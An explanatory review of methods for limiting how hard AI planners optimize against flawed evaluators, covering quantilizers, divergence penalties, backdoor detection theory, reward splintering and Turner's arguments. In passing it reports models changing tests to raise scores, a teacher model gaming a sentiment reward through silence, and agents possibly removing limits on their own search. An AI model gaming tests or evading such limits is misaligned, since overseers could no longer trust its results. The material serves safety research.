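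The guarantee also holds only on average over many runs, so an interval that is right 90% of the time could be wrong mostly on the plans that matter. The guarantee becomes invalid if the developers use the intervals to decide how strongly to optimize, because the optimizer's curse then applies to the safety estimate too. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) explains that estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the most ambitious one that looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

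Prinster and colleagues restore a guarantee by starting from a policy known to be safe. They limit how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and use data from the safe policy to set the limit. They begin with strict limits and relax them only while the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays below the user's tolerance. In their tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't be made. The method needs a safe policy and an accurate record of its failures, which is hard to get if nobody can recognize a misfire.

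### When detection is provably possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a detector can recognize an input that an adversary has arranged for a model to get wrong. They study a game with a function f that gives yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution, the trigger.
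3. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The VC dimension d measures how flexible the permitted functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. If computing time doesn't matter, the defender can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not otherwise.

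In the winning strategy, the defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample, learns a new function from those labels and compares the two functions on the suspect input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. The chance of failure is at most roughly 15dε, which is about 1.5% when d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

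This gives some hope of catching isolated errors inside the training distribution, such as those on the spheres, which a novelty score can't detect. But the theorem requires the trigger to be drawn at random before the attacker alters the function. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and altered functions could be interchangeable, and no detector could tell them apart. A planner is like an attacker who can choose the trigger, because its value model is fixed and it searches for the input where that model is most mistaken.

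Relearning also does little against a misunderstood concept. If a value model relies on captions, functions trained on its answers may learn to rely on them too, and they will then also label the frowning person happy. A frown captioned "happy" also lies outside the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Christiano and colleagues have a similar reservation about applying their result to an AI that behaves well only during training. The defence relies on a learning process similar to the one that produced the problem.

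Detection can be impossible with limited computing time, even when the function is fully visible. Christiano and colleagues prove this for circuits of practical size, under standard cryptographic assumptions, by scrambling the circuit so that nobody can efficiently find the altered answer. They don't expect ordinary training to produce this exact construction, but a trained network could be hard to interpret even if nobody scrambled it deliberately.

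Christiano and colleagues also found a case where detection is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, changing the answer on only a few of them requires an unusually long series of questions. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspect input and raise an alarm if the series is too long. This method examines how the tree computed its answer instead of how strange the input looks. They hope that similar methods exist for neural networks, although they have few examples so far.

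## Can a planner be built to search less hard?

The safeguards so far let the planner seek the highest score and try to catch its bad plans. Designers could instead limit how strongly it selects for score. The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of plans that designers trust, such as the actions a person would likely take. It ranks those plans by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random.

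Write B(x) for the probability of plan x under the base distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. Plans below the cutoff get no probability, and plans above it become 1/q times as likely as before. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(x) is the harm that plan x does, and is never negative, then the quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(x)c(x).

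The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm of a plan drawn straight from the base. Neither the value model nor the detector appears in this inequality. Their errors can affect which plans are in the top fraction, but not how much more likely those plans become.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A rule that makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely would exceed the limit if that plan were the only harmful one.

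In the million-plan example, an unflagged misfire has a base rate of one in a million, so q = 0.001 caps the risk at 0.1%. The planner could draw a million plans, discard the flagged ones and choose at random among the thousand with the highest scores. On average, one of that thousand is a misfire. With 100 million plans, about 100 of the top 100,000 are misfires, so the risk stays the same. For a planner that takes the top scorer, the same increase in plans raises the risk from 58% to almost 100%. The cap also holds if the unflagged misfires have the highest scores, which was the case that weakened the stop.

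| q | Average score of the ordinary plans it picks | Cap on the risk, with the detector | Cap on the risk, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1% | none |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | none | none |

Comparing fewer plans gives much the same protection. Best-of-N can't make any plan more than N times as likely as a single draw would, so best-of-1,000 has the same 0.1% cap, with an average score of about 3.2. *Explained Simply* suggests approximating a quantilizer this way, using a language model before any reinforcement learning as the source of plans. Like the earlier rule for random draws, the cap doesn't apply to a planner that improves its plans step by step.

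### What the base distribution has to supply

The 1/q limit applies to good outcomes too. If a fraction r of base plans solve the problem, the quantilizer solves it with probability at most r/q, so q must be at most 2r for it to succeed at least half the time. When one base plan in a thousand works, q can be 0.002, which caps the risk in the example at 0.05%. When one in a million works, the cap rises to 50%. Quantilizing therefore suits problems where base plans succeed far more often than they produce undetected misfires, and offers little for problems that people have almost no chance of solving.

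Human actions are the obvious choice for the base distribution, but ordinary actions aren't always safe to amplify. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer might also build a maximizer to do its work. This is unlikely if that step is very rare in the base distribution, but that assumption was safer in 2015 than it is today, because people now routinely hand tasks to AI systems.

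Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Write true value as U + I, where I is everything the score omits. If I is never more than c, and averages at least −k over the human demonstrations, then the quantilizer's average true value is at least

(average U) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

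The last term can be large. If 99% of demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 990, the hidden part averages zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. But if the harmful 1% also have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those and causes a hidden harm of 990 each time. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. One rewarded a car for moving right when the real task was to reach a finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximize the faulty score scored well but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them in all three. However, the quantilizers clearly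 beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

### Repeated choices

The limit applies to a single choice. If a planner makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 0.1% risk of a misfire, the chance of at least one misfire is about 63%.

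A quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step protects less well against harm that takes several steps. With q = 0.1, it can make each step ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become ten billion times as likely. If people take each step one time in ten, they complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts, but the quantilizer could complete it every time.

Designers can prevent this by treating the whole sequence as one plan and quantilizing once, but they give up much of the benefit. If ten daily scores are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, quantilizing every day at q = 0.1 raises the total by about 17.5 on average, while quantilizing once over complete ten-day plans raises it by about 5.5.

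### Penalties on distance from the base

Developers can instead penalize distance from the base policy, as they usually do when training chatbots. How much protection this gives depends on how they measure the distance. A quantilizer caps the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a plan becomes than it was under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average of that ratio over the selected plans, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 0.001. The last column gives the highest chance of a misfire that each limit permits if the base rate is one in a million.

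| What the rule limits | Limit | Highest chance of a misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Average likelihood ratio (chi-squared) | 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL) | 6.9 nats | 55% |

The KL limit is weak because logarithms grow slowly. Raising a misfire's probability from one in a million to one in two multiplies it by 500,000, but the logarithm of 500,000 is only about 13, and it has a weight of only one half in the KL average.

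The difference also appears in the million-plan example, where no errors are heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). If the penalty is light enough that the ordinary plans the policy picks average a score of 3, the policy chooses an unflagged misfire 98.5% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cutoff. At the same average score, the policy chooses an unflagged misfire about 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a quantilizer.

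*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops a chi-squared penalty for systems that draw many answers and return one. Its guarantee starts from the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, ε². If selection makes answers C times more likely on average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected size of the error on the selected answer to at most ε√C. For best-of-N, C is about N/2, so the limit grows with √N, from 16 times the typical error ε at 512 candidates to 64 times at 8,192.

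The new method separates the amount of search from the strength of selection:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the scores' excess over the cutoff, divided by β, averages one. Scores below the cutoff count as zero.
3. Draw answers again and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over the cutoff. Return the first one accepted.

A larger N brings the new method closer to its target policy but doesn't change the target, so more search doesn't weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method that only samples and scores answers can have a better guarantee. Best-of-N can fall short of it even with the ideal N. When the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on how much worse the method can do than a good policy falls by the same factor under the new method, but only by a factor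 of about 100 under best-of-N.

The measured gains were smaller than this might suggest. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on grade-school maths with 8,192 candidates. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with not selecting, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. Many differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for the new method but a fixed N for best-of-N. Choosing β in advance requires some idea of the reward model's error, and a developer who misjudges it may set the penalty too low.

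### When the base is itself a learned model

In practice the trusted source is usually a model that has learned to imitate people, and a planner can stay close to that model without staying close to the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the difference can be. If people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it one time in a thousand, a planner that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

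Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be given an extra clause: once a certain unprecedented event happens, do whatever maximizes the score. The amended program makes the same predictions about everything so far, so past data can't count against it. It gets less weight only because it is longer. If the clause adds 20 bits, the imitator gives the amended program about a millionth of the original's weight. A planner can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing while diverging from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, even if no person would ever behave that way.

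For a quantilizer choosing among whole policies, this would create a misfire that doesn't exist in human behaviour, with a base rate of about one in a million. With q = 0.001 the risk would still be at most 0.1%, but with q at one in a million there would be no protection. More training data helps very little. It uses up simple events, so the next new one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

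No real system is this open-minded, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited its KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the trained teacher learned to stay silent so that the student would too. Most of the allowed divergence was used in the first few turns. Once both sides had fallen silent, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

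GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator can consist entirely of conversations that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent like this even that often. If they are right, the imitator overestimates how often people behave in simple but strange ways. The experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that high-scoring policies are simple, because silence is simple whatever its score.

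Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator, from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, then anything close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator, and an action that the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Panels of value models have a similar problem, because they give no warning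 when every member makes the same mistake.

### Growing cautious when the reward splinters

Armstrong's proposal, in *Reward splintering for AI design*, keeps the search strong in familiar territory and weakens it only where the reward has splintered. The AI holds several candidate rewards r and gives each a weight f(r), which is larger if the candidate is simple and matches the labelled data. Write m(r) for the most the AI could expect to achieve if it maximized r. The measure of splintering is

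Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r).

This measure is the total the AI could get by maximizing each candidate separately, minus what it could get by maximizing the weighted mixture. If one plan is best for every candidate, the measure is zero. When the measure passes a threshold, the AI either becomes conservative, for example by ranking plans by roughly the lowest score any candidate gives them, or asks people for more labels.

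In the captioned faces example, suppose the count of smiles and the count of "happy" captions each have a weight of one half. One plan produces ten smiling people with matching captions, and another produces 100 frowning people captioned "happy". Maximizing each count separately gives 10 smiles and 100 captions, for a weighted total of 55. The best single plan for the mixture scores 50, so the measure is 5. If that passes the threshold, ranking plans by the lower of their two counts selects the one with ten smiling people.

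This is a better signal than a familiarity score in one respect, because it depends on the plans a search would find. But the AI becomes cautious only if its candidates include the right ones. If every candidate relies on captions, the measure is zero and the AI makes 100 frowning people. If a candidate counts smiles but has too little weight, the measure stays below the threshold. The caution therefore depends on a detector, and the AI still searches at full strength wherever that detector finds nothing wrong.

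An alarm also doesn't show what the right response is. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* discusses a circuit that would detect when an AI is confused, and points out that the cause could be splintering or something harmless. Asking people helps until the AI can predict how each wording of a question will influence the answer, because it would then be choosing its own reward when it chose the question. Armstrong suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a capable enough AI could also influence how people label those examples, and that people could then teach it nothing more.

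### Do capable agents search against their own evaluators?

All of these methods restrain a planner that would otherwise look for whatever its evaluator rates highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that designers shouldn't build such a planner, and that capable agents don't have to work that way. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son wants his mother to rate him as hard-working, so he gains from any trick that would fool her. In the other, he cares about working hard. He leaves his friends when they start talking about a video game, because he expects it to distract him in class. He compares a few options as he goes, but he has no reason to look for the plan that would seem most like hard work.

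Turner's other example is a person who cares about a brother. That care is surely imperfect, yet people don't expect that becoming much more intelligent would lead them to ruin a brother's life. They can foresee that rating a trillion plans and taking the top one would be a bad way to decide, so they would decide some other way. Turner accepts that such an agent can still overrate a bad plan, but it would have come across the plan by accident. If one plan in a million is an unflagged misfire and the agent compares only ten plans, the chance that they include a misfire is about one in 100,000.

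One reply is that people avoid the problem only because they search so weakly. Another is that weak search may not remain competitive. Some tasks offer no human examples to copy and no chance to practise, so an agent has to search through a model of the world, guided by a learned evaluator. More search improves results up to a point, as the rising part of the overoptimization curves shows, so developers have a strong incentive to use more of it. Turner's defenders answer that considering every plan is far too inefficient, so capable agents will have to choose carefully what to think about.

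An agent's long-term goals may also give it a reason to undo limits on its own search. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays. On Wednesday, the person regrets passing up free money the day before and tries to prevent it from happening again. Competent research needs some long-term goals, and Gillen argues that these give an agent a reason to merge or remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. The agent might likewise remove a habit of not searching too hard. Gillen is unsure how strong the incentive is or how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

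Training can also do the searching for the agent. The counselling model came to begin most of its replies with "Okay" without having to compare plans or aim for a high score, because reinforcement learning tried many replies and strengthened whatever the reward model scored highly. An agent that never looks for flaws in an evaluator can still have habits that exploit them. It is less dangerous than an agent that does look for flaws, since it stops acquiring such habits when training ends.

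Turner's argument works best when an agent's values are roughly right and its judgments of particular plans are noisy. An agent that foresees being fooled can then avoid the kinds of thinking that would fool it. But if an agent's concept has splintered and it has learned to care about captions, it won't regard a frown captioned "happy" as a trap, because the picture is a success by its own values. It would make such pictures even without searching for errors in its evaluator.

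Researchers could test parts of this dispute by planting a flaw in an evaluator, freezing a trained agent and giving it more and more time to plan. If strong search is the problem, the agent should exploit the flaw more often as its planning time grows. If Turner is right, an agent that cares about the task should leave the flaw alone, or report it, even after reading a description of it. The researchers could then resume training with rewards for results and see whether the agent still leaves the flaw alone. METR's researchers saw models change tests to raise their scores, which is evidence that some trained agents do optimize for the evaluation. But those models had probably been rewarded in training for passing tests, so their behavior is weak evidence about agents trained in other ways.
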